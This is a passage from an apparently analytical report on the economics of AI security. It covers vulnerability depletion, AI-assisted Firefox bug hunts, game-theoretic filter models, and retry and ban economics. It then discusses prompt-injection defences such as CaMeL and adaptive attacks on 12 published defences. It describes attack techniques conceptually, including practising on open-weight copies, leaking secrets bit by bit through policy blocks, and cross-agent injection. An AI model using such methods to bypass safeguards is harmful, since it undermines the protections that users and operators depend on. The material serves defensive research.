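When holes vary more widely in rarity, the decline has no natural end. Suppose there are as many holes with a discovery chance between 0.1% and 1% per round as between 1% and 10%, and so on down the scale. After *t* rounds, the developer has found most holes with a chance well above 1/*t* and few well below it. Most new discoveries are then holes with a chance near 1/*t*, and the number found per round falls roughly in proportion to 1/*t*. Each time the developer doubles the total search effort, it finds about as many new holes as it did in the previous doubling.

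Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* summarises an argument by the security researcher Ross Anderson that a long tail of rare holes favours attackers. An attacker needs only one hole, while the developer has to find them all. With the 90 rare holes left in the first example, an attacker with a tenth of the developer's search capacity would find one about every 11 rounds. The developer would have less than a 10% chance of finding that same hole in the next ten rounds.

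### What decades of software bugs suggest

Software offers some evidence on whether finding security holes depletes them, because engineers have counted them for decades. Rescorla looked for depletion in 1,391 vulnerabilities from a public database, after cleaning the data. He examined one release each of Windows NT, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux, and found no statistically significant fit to either a straight line or an exponential decline for any of them. When he grouped the holes by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Pooling all the data, which biased the result towards depletion, gave a half-life of about 2.5 years. He couldn't rule out zero depletion.

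The database often didn't show when a hole had first appeared. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter addressed this by tracing each hole through the version history of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. Of the 140 holes reported over 7.5 years, 87 were already in the code at the start. Later releases could not add to this group, so it comes close to the case where *m* is zero. Reports of these holes fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second.

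The decline was slow, and half of the reported original holes survived for at least 2.6 years. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models, and only a logarithmic model fitted well. In that model, the reporting rate eventually falls like 1/*t*, as it does with a long tail. Their estimates imply one report every 20 days at the start and one every 42 days at the end. If the same curve continued, the rate would take nearly seven years to halve and more than 13 further years to halve again. They also estimated that people had found 67.6% of the original holes, but that figure is hard to interpret because the total in a logarithmic model grows without limit.

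The other 53 holes arrived with later code. The second release in the study added 33 reported holes per million lines of new or changed code, compared with 8.6 per million in the original. That release introduced encryption and key-management software, so some of the new holes came with new security features. Ozment and Schechter suspect that such code also attracts more bug hunters. The main weakness of both studies is that neither measured how hard people were looking, so fewer reports can mean either fewer holes or less interest in finding them.

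In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both became more secure with time, but newer code was not necessarily safer than older code. *Software Security Economics*, a study of Mozilla, Apache and Tomcat, found no evidence that the rate of fixes falls over time, and that most holes needed only one fix. In the stock-and-flow model, a low *r* and a steady inflow would produce a flat rate of fixes, even if the stock had settled at a low level.

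### The AI bug hunts of 2026

The search for software holes improved abruptly in 2026, when developers handed much of it to AI models. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* describes two searches of its Firefox browser with models from the AI company Anthropic. The first, with Claude Opus 4.6, led to fixes for 22 holes in Firefox 148. The second, with the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, led to fixes for 271 in Firefox 150.

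Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Firefox received 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. One of the holes was 15 years old and another 20, and some were in code that automated tools had already tested heavily. The April surge seems much more likely to come from a jump in *d*, applied to many existing holes that earlier methods rarely found, than from the browser suddenly becoming worse.

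It is hard to tell whether the surge has passed. *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (TecStudio, 2026) counted 167 security fixes in an October release. In November, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found another 81 holes, according to *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (EconoTimes, 2026). These counts cover different periods and different searchers, so they don't form a trend. Firefox also moved to faster releases in September. Braun and Kerschbaumer add in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (2026) that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory-safety hole it finds, instead of grouping them. They warn that advisory counts alone are not a reliable measure of security.

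Security fixes now take up 27% of Firefox's engineering effort, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to 何 (2026) in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*, an article for a Taiwanese news site. 何 also reports that Google fixed a record 429 security holes in its Chrome browser in June. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes using AI to automate both finding and fixing such holes.

Mozilla expects the defenders to win, because "the defects are finite". In May it said it had not yet found all of Firefox's existing holes. A finite stock of defects runs out only if new code stops adding to it, so Mozilla's plan to scan each code change as it arrives may matter more in the long run than clearing the backlog. If the scan catches holes before release, it lowers both *m* and *r*.

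Design changes can do the same. After researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's protective sandbox by the same kind of route, Mozilla changed the design to close all such routes instead of fixing each case. Mozilla later found in its logs that the AI models had tried this kind of route many times and failed.

### Where a neural network differs from a browser

Mozilla is optimistic because engineers build a browser from modules so that humans can reason about whether each part is correct, which limits how complicated its flaws can be. A neural network has no comparable parts that a person can read and check. Mozilla also warns that if AI writes more of a browser's code and people stop understanding it, the complexity of bugs may grow at least as fast as the ability to find them.

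The stock-and-flow model also works only if holes can be counted. Crashes with separate causes in the code count as separate bugs, but two jailbreaks that differ by a few words could be one hole or two, and counting every working input separately would make the stock astronomically large. For a language model, it makes more sense to treat the stock as the share of a specified set of attacks that succeeds.

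Software fixes are easier to contain and check than fixes to a language model. A programmer often changes only a few lines, and the AI searches at Mozilla produced test cases that anyone could rerun to see whether the browser still failed. Retraining changes parameters that the model uses for many other tasks, and deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement. The low *r* in the software studies may therefore not apply to language models.

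New weaknesses may also arrive differently in language models than in conventional software. At the end of the OpenBSD study, at least 61% of the code was unchanged from the start. A language model trained from scratch shares no parameters with its predecessor, so its release could remove many old weaknesses at once and introduce many others. But developers reuse data and training methods, and at least one jailbreak that worked on a release from the Chinese developer DeepSeek also worked on the next.

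Language models compare more favourably on delivering fixes. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested what attackers could learn from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, used about $1,000 of computing to identify the underlying security holes and produce attacks that compromised six recent Firefox releases. A developer that runs a language model on its own servers can patch it for everyone at once, but it can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

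Rescorla's analysis shows why the delay matters. Let *p* be the chance that attackers would have found a hole on their own. Disclosing the hole with a fix reduces the total harm only if

*p*(*C*₁ + *C*₂) > *C*₂,

where *C*₁ is the damage from secret attacks before disclosure and *C*₂ the damage from public attacks afterwards, while users are still updating. If *C*₁ is a fifth of *C*₂, disclosure pays only when *p* is above 83%. When a patch reaches everyone at once, *C*₂ is close to zero, and the case against disclosure mostly disappears.

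### When the payoffs change between rounds

New tools can change the success rates of known attacks as well as open new holes. Suppose a new tool raises attack A's success against the B filter from 50% to 70%. The developer should now run the A filter on 50% of requests instead of 37.5%, and the value of the game rises from 35% to 40%. A developer who keeps the old mixture lets through 47.5% of attack A, so its exploitability rises from zero to 7.5 points even though its defense is the same.

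Averages need not settle when payoffs change, even if the equilibrium stays in the same place. Fiez, Sim and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* for zero-sum games whose payoffs vary on a repeating schedule, as they might with the time of day or the season.

The *xy* game shows how this can happen. When both players adjust continuously, they circle the equilibrium at *x* = 0, *y* = 0. If the payoffs are multiplied by a stake that alternates between 1 and 3, the equilibrium doesn't move, but both players adjust three times as fast when the stake is 3. Suppose play starts at *x* = 0, *y* = 1, and the stake is 1 while *x* is positive and 3 while *x* is negative. Then *x* is positive three-quarters of the time, and its average approaches 1/π, or about 0.32, instead of zero.

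Fiez and colleagues proved that each side's average payoff still approaches the average value of the games in the schedule when two players with finitely many strategies use "follow the regularized leader" rules. In the *xy* example, a moment at stake 3 counts three times as much towards the payoff as a moment at stake 1, and the average of *x* is zero if it is weighted the same way. A developer who wanted to deploy a mixture of its past defences would therefore have to weight each one by the stake when it was in use.

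The *xy* example depends on a coincidence, because the stakes change exactly in step with the players' cycle. If each stage of the schedule lasted 1% longer, the errors would cancel, but only over about 100 repetitions. For a developer with a limited number of rounds, a near coincidence could be almost as bad as an exact one. The players' cycling is more robust. Fiez and colleagues proved that Poincaré recurrence, the endless return to near the starting point, carries over from fixed games to games that change on a repeating schedule, provided the equilibrium stays fixed. They also give games in which recurrence fails when either condition is missing.

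A learner can follow a moving equilibrium only if it learns faster than the equilibrium moves. Suppose a learning rule multiplies the distance from the current equilibrium by ρ each round, with ρ below 1, and the equilibrium then moves by at most δ. The distance eventually stays within about δ/(1 − ρ). In the *xy* game, extragradient with steps of 0.1 has a ρ of about 0.995, so the players could be as far as about 200δ from the equilibrium. With steps of 0.7, the limit is about 7.5δ. If the equilibrium eventually stops moving, the distance shrinks to zero.

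Ordinary gradient learning gives no such guarantee in a zero-sum game. Fiez and colleagues note that existing results on tracking a moving equilibrium require a strongly monotone game, roughly one that pulls the players towards equilibrium in proportion to their distance from it. In the *xy* game the players circle the equilibrium, so when it moves, nothing pulls them towards its new position.

### When the attacks respond to the defence

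Attacks also change in response to the defence. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied models whose use changes the data they will face next. If a bank charges a borrower a higher interest rate because it predicts default, the higher rate makes default more likely. The researchers asked when repeated retraining on the latest data will reach a stable point, where the model is already the best one for the data its own use produces.

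Let θ stand for the model's parameters, and let the loss measure how badly the model does on a piece of data. The answer depends on three numbers:

- ε is the data's sensitivity to the model. When θ changes by one unit, the distribution of the data shifts by at most ε units.
- β is the smoothness of the loss. When either θ or a piece of data changes by one unit, the slope of the loss changes by at most β.
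- γ is the strength of the loss's curvature. When θ changes by one unit, the slope of the loss changes by at least γ.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if ε is smaller than γ/β. When θ changes by one unit, the data shift by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Because the loss curves at a rate of at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most εβ/γ. Each retraining therefore multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ, and the distance shrinks to zero if this factor is below 1.

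Suppose a developer chooses a filter's strictness θ to match the level of disguise *z* in recent attacks. The loss is ½(θ − *z*)², which penalizes the filter for being too loose and missing attacks or too strict and blocking honest users. With this loss, β and γ are both 1. Attackers start with a disguise level of 1 and add half a unit for each unit of strictness, so *z* = 1 + 0.5θ and ε is 0.5. The developer starts with no filter and sets the strictness to 1, then 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching a stable point at 2.

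If attackers added 1.5 units instead, the strictness would go from 1 to 2.5 to 4.75 and keep growing. Smaller steps wouldn't stop the growth. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) proves for an example of this kind that gradient steps of any size diverge when ε is above γ/β.

A developer may be able to lower ε by making adaptation harder. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, loan applicants alter their records to get a better score, which takes effort proportional to the square of the change. Doubling the effort required halves ε. Attackers who have to rebuild their methods after each patch would have a lower ε than those who only have to reword a request.

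The filter game fails the test in two ways. The attacker switches entirely from attack A to attack B once the A filter is used on more than 37.5% of requests, so a tiny change in the defence can change the attacks completely, and no finite ε can bound that response. The developer's loss is also linear in the probability of using each filter, so γ is zero. Perdomo and colleagues show that when γ is zero, retraining can jump between extremes forever, however small ε is. Many attackers with different costs would respond more smoothly as a group, and a penalty for changing the defence would raise γ. But the loss of a large neural network generally lacks the required curvature, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the three conditions fails.

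*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable point can be the worst choice available, even when retraining converges to it. Suppose a developer puts effort θ, between 0 and 1, into a scheme for reporting jailbreaks. The net benefit is θ*z* minus ½θ² for the effort, where *z* is the number of outsiders taking part, in suitable units. Participation depends on how well the developer runs the scheme, with *z* = 0.75θ. The net benefit is therefore 0.25θ², which is greatest at full effort and zero at no effort.

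A developer who takes last round's participation as given will choose θ = *z*. Starting from full effort, it cuts back to 0.75, then 0.56, then 0.42, because fewer people take part each time. Each cut is the best response to the latest data, but repeated cuts eventually close the scheme. The convergence theorem still holds, because ε is 0.75 and γ/β is 1. Perdomo and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a stable point can be from the best one, but here the bound is 1.5 and θ has a range of 1, so it rules nothing out. The bound becomes useful when ε is small.

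The basic theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which stops being true when attackers get new tools. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) lets part of the data change for reasons unrelated to the model. If half of the attacks would arrive in the same form whatever the developer did, the effective sensitivity is halved. The strictness example with an ε of 1.5 would then have an effective ε of 0.75, and retraining would no longer diverge.

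But the stable point now moves whenever the outside attacks change. If the disguise level of those attacks rises by 0.1 per round, the stable strictness rises by 0.2 per round. Each retraining closes only a quarter of the gap between the developer's strictness and the stable point, so the developer eventually trails it by 0.8 for as long as the rise continues.

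## When the attacker sees the defence and can try again

A developer usually puts a defence in place before attackers respond to it. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it and plays a best response. Attackers can also try again after a failure, so a defence that limits them to a 35% success rate per attempt may protect much less than it seems to.

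### Hiding the draw

In the two-filter example, if attackers know which filter is in use, the developer does best with filter B, which limits their success rate to 50%. Choosing a filter at random and hiding which one was chosen lowers that limit to 35%, even if attackers know the probabilities and exactly how both filters work.

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) points out that committing to a random mixture differs from picking at random which option to commit to. Suppose the developer draws one filter each morning, using the equilibrium probabilities, and attackers find out which one. They send attack B on A-filter days and attack A on B-filter days, and succeed 53.75% of the time on average, which is worse for the developer than running the B filter every day.

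Attackers may learn the draw for only a share λ of their attempts. The equilibrium mixture then lets through 35 + 18.75λ percent of attempts, which is less than the B filter's 50% as long as λ is below 0.8. Above that, the developer does better using the B filter alone. Making a new draw for every request keeps λ low, because knowing the last draw doesn't help attackers predict the next.

In a zero-sum game, the best mixture of defences to commit to is also an equilibrium mixture, so a developer doesn't need to know whether attackers are watching. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) extends this result, under one restriction, to games in which security forces guard targets. The result no longer holds when an attacker can hit several targets at once, as attackers of AI systems often can.

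In other games, commitment can be worth more, but the gain is fragile. In one of Conitzer's examples, the leader gets 1 if both players choose at the same time, 2 if she commits to a particular action, and almost 2.5 if she commits to taking that action slightly more than half the time. At exactly half, the follower has two equally good replies, one of which gives the leader 2.5 and the other 0.5. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) proves that when the leader's best commitment involves randomness, the follower almost always has an equally good reply that hurts her. A small safety margin reduces her payoff only slightly, since taking the action 51% of the time still earns 2.49.

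### What another try is worth

If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 35% per try, the chance of at least one success in five tries is 1 − 0.65⁵, or about 88%.

| Number of tries | B filter, known to the attacker | Hidden random choice | Benefit of hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 35% | 15 points |
| 2 | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
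| 5 | 97% | 88% | 8 points |
| 10 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 1 point |

Hiding the filter helps a great deal against someone with one or two tries and hardly at all against someone with ten.

In *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, Yang (2018) found that adding randomness to systems that detect spam and network intrusions made them more resistant to evasion. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed how retries can reverse this benefit. They call the problem the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in.

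Suppose an attacker has 100 different attacks with an average success rate of 35%. Against a fixed defence, 35 of them might always work and 65 never, so repeating a failed attack gains nothing and the attacker has to invent a new one. If the defence is random and each attack works 35% of the time, the attacker can just repeat the attacks that fail, and about 88 of the 100 will have worked at least once after five rounds.

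Lucas and colleagues tested this on an image classifier that adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. The classifier became easier to fool as the number of tries grew, but a version that used the same noise every time didn't.

They also checked whether randomness helped against attackers who optimise their inputs. For two of three published defences, a fixed version was about as robust as the random one. For the third, fixing the noise cut accuracy under attack from 88% to 67%, but rotating among three fixed noise patterns restored it. Most of the protection had come from parts of the defences other than the randomness. The filter game is less discouraging, because its two filters have different weaknesses and hiding the choice between them lowers the chance that a single try succeeds.

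Real attempts are rarely independent. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 independent attempts, but warns that the formula may not hold when attackers adapt or some requests are harder than others. In three measurements of prompt injection against Anthropic's Claude models, the success rate over repeated attempts was well below what the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat report results for two older models, and Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 covers a newer one.

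| Model and setting | Success per try | Success after many tries | If tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Fable 5.1, coding, with injection detectors | 2.05% | 18 of 40 scenarios after 200 | 98%, or 39 of 40 |

This is probably because some targets are much harder to break than others. If half of all targets broke on 4% of tries and the other half never did, the average success rate would be 2% per try, but 200 tries would break only half of the targets. Retries eventually break every target only if all of them are at least slightly weak, and a low average success rate doesn't show whether they are.

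### Limits, bans and logs

Lucas and colleagues assume that each attempt takes few resources and carries little risk, and that a successful attack is worth a lot. A developer that runs its own model can make attempts take more resources and carry more risk.

A rate limit only slows an attacker down. Someone with a 2% chance per try needs 50 tries on average, which takes five days at ten tries a day. That may give the developer enough time to notice and patch, but an attacker with 100 accounts can make the same 50 tries in an hour or less. Rate limits therefore work best where accounts are hard to get.

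Bans limit the chance of ever succeeding from one account. If the developer detects a failed attempt with probability *d* and closes the account, the attacker succeeds before losing the account with probability

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

With a 2% chance of success per try and a 10% chance of detection, an attacker has a 17% chance of succeeding before being banned. Without bans, a patient attacker would eventually succeed. If the chance per try is 35%, the attacker's chance of succeeding before a ban rises to 84%, so bans work much better when attacks are already difficult. Bans also make hidden randomness useful again. If every failure led to a ban, choosing filters at random would limit each account to a 35% chance of success, compared with 50% for the B filter.

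An attacker whose account is closed can open another, so it is often more useful to treat a ban as an added cost. If an attempt costs *k* and a new account costs *a*, the average cost of an attempt rises to *k* + (1 − *p*)*da*. When attempts cost 1 and accounts cost 20, the bans in the 2% example raise the average cost of a first success from 50 to 148. Bans also have a downside for the developer, because any detector sometimes closes the accounts of honest users.

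Logs can help a developer patch a successful attack sooner, though they don't prevent its first success. In the 2% example, an attacker fails an average of 49 times before succeeding, and the developer can study the logs of those failures. If the developer then patches the hole after ten uses instead of 1,000, the attack is far less useful to whoever found it.

Prompt injection weakens these controls because the agent runs on the victim's account, and banning that account would punish the wrong person. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send one malicious e-mail to a thousand inboxes, which amounts to a thousand attempts without logging in. But Anthropic also notes in its system card that real attackers usually don't know the exact setup they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

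### Practising on a copy

If a developer publishes a model's weights, the parameters that determine its behaviour, anyone can run the model privately, where nobody else can log or block their attempts. An attacker can fail thousands of times on their own copy and send the live system only the attacks that worked.

Suppose an attacker tests 500 attacks on a copy of the system and ten of them work. Because the live system differs somewhat from the copy, each of the ten has a 30% chance of working there. Trying them in turn gives the attacker a 97% chance of success, compared with 18% for ten untested attacks that each have a 2% chance. If each failure has a 10% chance of getting the account banned, an attacker who tested on the copy still succeeds from a single account about 80% of the time.

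Attackers can also practise on an inexact copy, such as an earlier model. In Anthropic's coding tests, the security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged against Fable 5.1, where it broke 18 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic also reports that browser attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7 still succeeded against later models without additional safeguards. Keeping a new model's weights secret may therefore protect it less than the developer expects if attackers can freely use a similar older model.

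The outcome of a random draw is one of the few things a defender can still keep secret after the whole design leaks. An attacker with copies of both filters can measure all four success rates but still can't predict the next draw.

### When an attacker should give up

Retries make it hard to push the chance of eventual success to zero, but each try costs something, so the loop can still settle in the sense of cost. Let *N* be the average number of tries up to a first success. The attacker always makes one try and starts again after a failure, so *N* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*N*, which gives *N* = 1/*p*. If each try costs *k*, a first success costs *k*/*p* on average. A rational attacker with a prize worth *V* doesn't start if *k*/*p* is more than *V*. This is the same test as for a single attempt, because *k*/*p* is more than *V* exactly when *k* is more than *pV*.

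An attacker who knows *p*, the chance that each try succeeds, has no reason to stop after a failure, because the odds of the next try are the same. Real attackers don't know *p*, so each failure suggests that the target may be one of the hard ones. Suppose half of all targets give way on 4% of tries and the rest never do. If success is worth 100 and each try costs 1, another try is worthwhile only while the attacker thinks there is at least a 25% chance that the target can be broken. The attacker's estimate falls below that after 27 failures. An attacker who stops at that point breaks about a third of all targets, although half are breakable.

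A developer could therefore aim to patch until *k*/*p* exceeds the prize of every attacker it expects. This is a more realistic goal than having no holes, but it can fail in several ways.

If the prize in the last example rises from 100 to 10,000, the attacker makes up to 147 tries and breaks nearly every breakable target. To deter an attacker with a prize of a million and a price of 1 per try, the developer would have to push *p* below one in a million. A group that wants help with a weapon might have a prize that large, or might not make this kind of calculation at all.

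Attackers also share what they find. Suppose a universal jailbreak costs 1,000 to find and is worth 10 to each of 500 people. None of them would look for it alone, but it is worth 5,000 to the group. Once someone posts it, each of the others pays only for a single try. The developer therefore has to compare *k*/*p* with the exploit's total value to everyone who might use it before the patch.

Automation lowers *k*, so the cost of breaking a model can fall even if the model hasn't changed. If software cuts the cost of a try from $10 to one cent, the developer has to make each try 1,000 times less likely to succeed to keep the attacker's expected cost the same.

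Averages can also be misleading when many people attempt an attack for fun. If 10,000 people each make one attempt with a 0.1% chance of success, about ten will succeed, even if the attempt made no financial sense for any of them.

### Taking options away from the attacker

A developer can also remove attacks from the game instead of blocking them one at a time. If the product's design made attack B impossible, the developer could run the A filter permanently, and only 10% of attacks would get through. If the design made attack A impossible instead, running the B filter would limit the rate to 20%. Both rates are lower than 35%, and neither side would then have a reason to randomise or switch. An impossible attack also has a *p* of zero, so retries don't help and no prize would make it worth trying.

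For AI agents, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, build on one principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs that follow it to different degrees:

- The agent only selects from a fixed list of actions, and never reads the results.
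- The agent fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside data.
- Separate models each read one document and return something very limited, such as yes or no.
- A model with tools gives instructions to a second model, which reads untrusted text but has no tools.
- The agent writes a complete program in advance, and ordinary software runs it.
- The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer, so that instructions hidden in the request can't affect the answer.

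The third design limits what an attacker can achieve. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and e-mail them to the accounts department. If one model reads all the files and also sends the e-mail, a malicious file might cause it to send private documents to a stranger. If a separate model reads each file and can only answer whether that file is an invoice, the worst outcome is that the malicious file is wrongly included in the e-mail.

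Limiting an agent's permissions also reduces what an attacker can gain. An agent that can read a calendar but not send e-mail can't leak the calendar by e-mail, and one that can pay at most $50 can't lose more than that to a thief. Asking the user to confirm each risky action may also limit the loss, though Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired users approve unsafe actions.

All of these designs work by preventing the agent from doing some tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a general-purpose agent is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current kinds of language model.

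### CaMeL's guarantee and its price

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-studied design of this type. A privileged model receives the user's request but no outside data, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs something from an e-mail or a web page, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model that has no tools. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable that the privileged model never reads. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the interpreter also tags every value with its source and permitted readers, and checks those tags against a policy before each tool call.

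Suppose a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss. The program reads the calendar, has the quarantined model format the entries, and e-mails the result to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can change the text of that e-mail, but can't change the address or add a second e-mail. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but can't add new steps. The property doesn't depend on how easily an injection fools the quarantined model, so it also holds against adaptive attackers with unlimited tries.

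This protection makes agents less useful. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, with comparable task performance. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports less favourable results from rerunning CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with two models. Without CaMeL's policy checks, the agents completed 67% and 71% of the tasks, and five of 622 attacks succeeded. With the checks, none of 588 attacks succeeded, but both agents completed only 37.5% of the tasks.

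The checks therefore halved the agents' usefulness while stopping fewer than 1% of the attacks. Sixteen tasks give only a rough estimate. The benchmark's attacks were also fixed in advance, so the checks might matter more against an attacker who knew they were missing. Most of the protection came from separating planning from reading. In about two-thirds of the pairs of task and attack, the attack needed an action that the agent's program would never contain.

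Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without policy checks on systems in which several agents work together. Across five models, CaMeL lowered the success rate on professional tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. On their extension of AgentDojo, it cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of that drop came from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, though the researchers caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might have succeeded. A developer who uses a strong model may therefore be giving up usefulness mainly for a guarantee rather than for a large measured improvement in security. This lost usefulness corresponds to the cost *c* of the broad filter, and it seems to be shrinking as models get better at planning.

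Garby and colleagues recovered most of the loss with their own agent, whose planner can approve particular uses of untrusted data before seeing any of it. With its checks on, the agent completed 75% of the banking tasks using GPT-5.2. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

A looser version of the design may give little protection. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that a filter using CaMeL's policy idea to screen the commands agents type to operate a computer left the attack success rate roughly unchanged. The experiment didn't use CaMeL's full interpreter, so the result applies only to that adaptation.

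### What gets past CaMeL

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so it offers no protection against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. Attackers can also still have some influence over which of a program's existing branches runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) studied this in agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Such an agent needs a long program with a branch for everything it might encounter, about 40 branches on average, compared with four for AgentDojo. Misleading content on the screen could send the agent down a legitimate branch to an attacker's website. The researchers tried two kinds of cross-check, and attacks got past both.

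The loss of usefulness was also larger. Of 109 tasks that an unprotected agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed, the protected version completed 28% at the first attempt and 57% when it could try five different programs. The 57% applies only if someone can tell which of the five programs worked.

The guarantee can also fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. One read a database, one coordinated the work, and one sent messages. The coordinating agent put text from the database into its instructions to the messaging agent, which treated the whole message as trusted and so sent job applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers proved that this weakness exists in practically any hierarchy of such agents that handles untrusted data. Their repair sends instructions and data between agents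 through separate channels. It stopped every attack in their tests but lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average.

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter sometimes fails to mark a value as secret when the value depends on a secret. They also describe how an attacker can use CaMeL's retry loop to extract a secret one bit at a time, because whether the policy blocks each attempt can reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question. Twenty bits are enough to identify any whole-dollar bank balance up to about a million dollars. CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its tracking is sound, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that features inherited from Python make such guarantees difficult. Engineers can fix flaws like these as they would in other software, and Garby and colleagues built their own interpreter with machine-checked proofs that rule out this class of error.

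Better engineering won't help when the user's task is to follow instructions in untrusted text. Both successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent occurred when the user told it to make the payment specified in a file that the attacker had replaced. The agent did what the user had asked. A policy could block all payments based on files, but it would also block legitimate ones.

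## How to tell a settled defence from a weak attacker

Few defences offer a guarantee like CaMeL's, so developers mostly judge a defence by attacking it. The success rate they measure is only a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve, so a rate that stays flat across rounds can mean either that the defence is strong or that the red team has stopped finding better attacks. In the two-filter example, a red team that knew only attack A would measure a steady 10% against the A filter and never discover how well attack B works.

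Real measurements depend on the attacker in the same way. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, 2025) tested whether language models could break published defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a classifier. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13% of the defences and Claude Opus 4 broke 30%. On a set of easier practice defences, the two models did about equally well, at 75% and 79%. Success on easy targets therefore doesn't establish that an attacker is strong.

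### Twelve defences that had looked strong

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences for language models, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero. Two of them, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, and the other ten are meant to stop prompt injection. They work in four ways:

- Prompting defences add instructions or markers that keep the model on its intended task.
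- Training defences teach the model to resist examples of known attacks.
- Filters are separate models that screen text for attacks.
- Secret-knowledge defences run a hidden check, such as whether the model can still repeat a secret key after reading suspicious text.

Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. Their automated attackers all propose an attack, score the result, keep the most promising attempts and try again. One kind uses the target model's gradients, another is a language model that learns from rewards, and a third has a language model rewrite earlier attempts. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

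Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, gives the success rates from the paper's main chart:

| Type | Defence | Fixed or weak attack | Adaptive automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | 0% | 99% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | 8% | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | 62% | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% |
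| Filter | Protect AI | 15% | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% |
| Filter | PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
| Filter | Model Armor | 0% | 90% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | 0% | 80% |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | 0% | 89% |

The first column of rates doesn't always match what a defence's designers reported. For example, MetaSecAlign's designers reported 2%. Several other figures match tests that Nasr and colleagues ran themselves with a fixed attack. Model Armor's rate is 0% in the chart but 28% in the paper's detailed results. These discrepancies are small compared with the gap between the two columns.

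Competitors beat all 40 challenges, though some defences made their work harder. With MELON added to one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of successful submissions fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. But when the organisers added PromptGuard to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. A filter is unlikely to help attackers that much, so the increase probably reflects who took part and how hard they tried.

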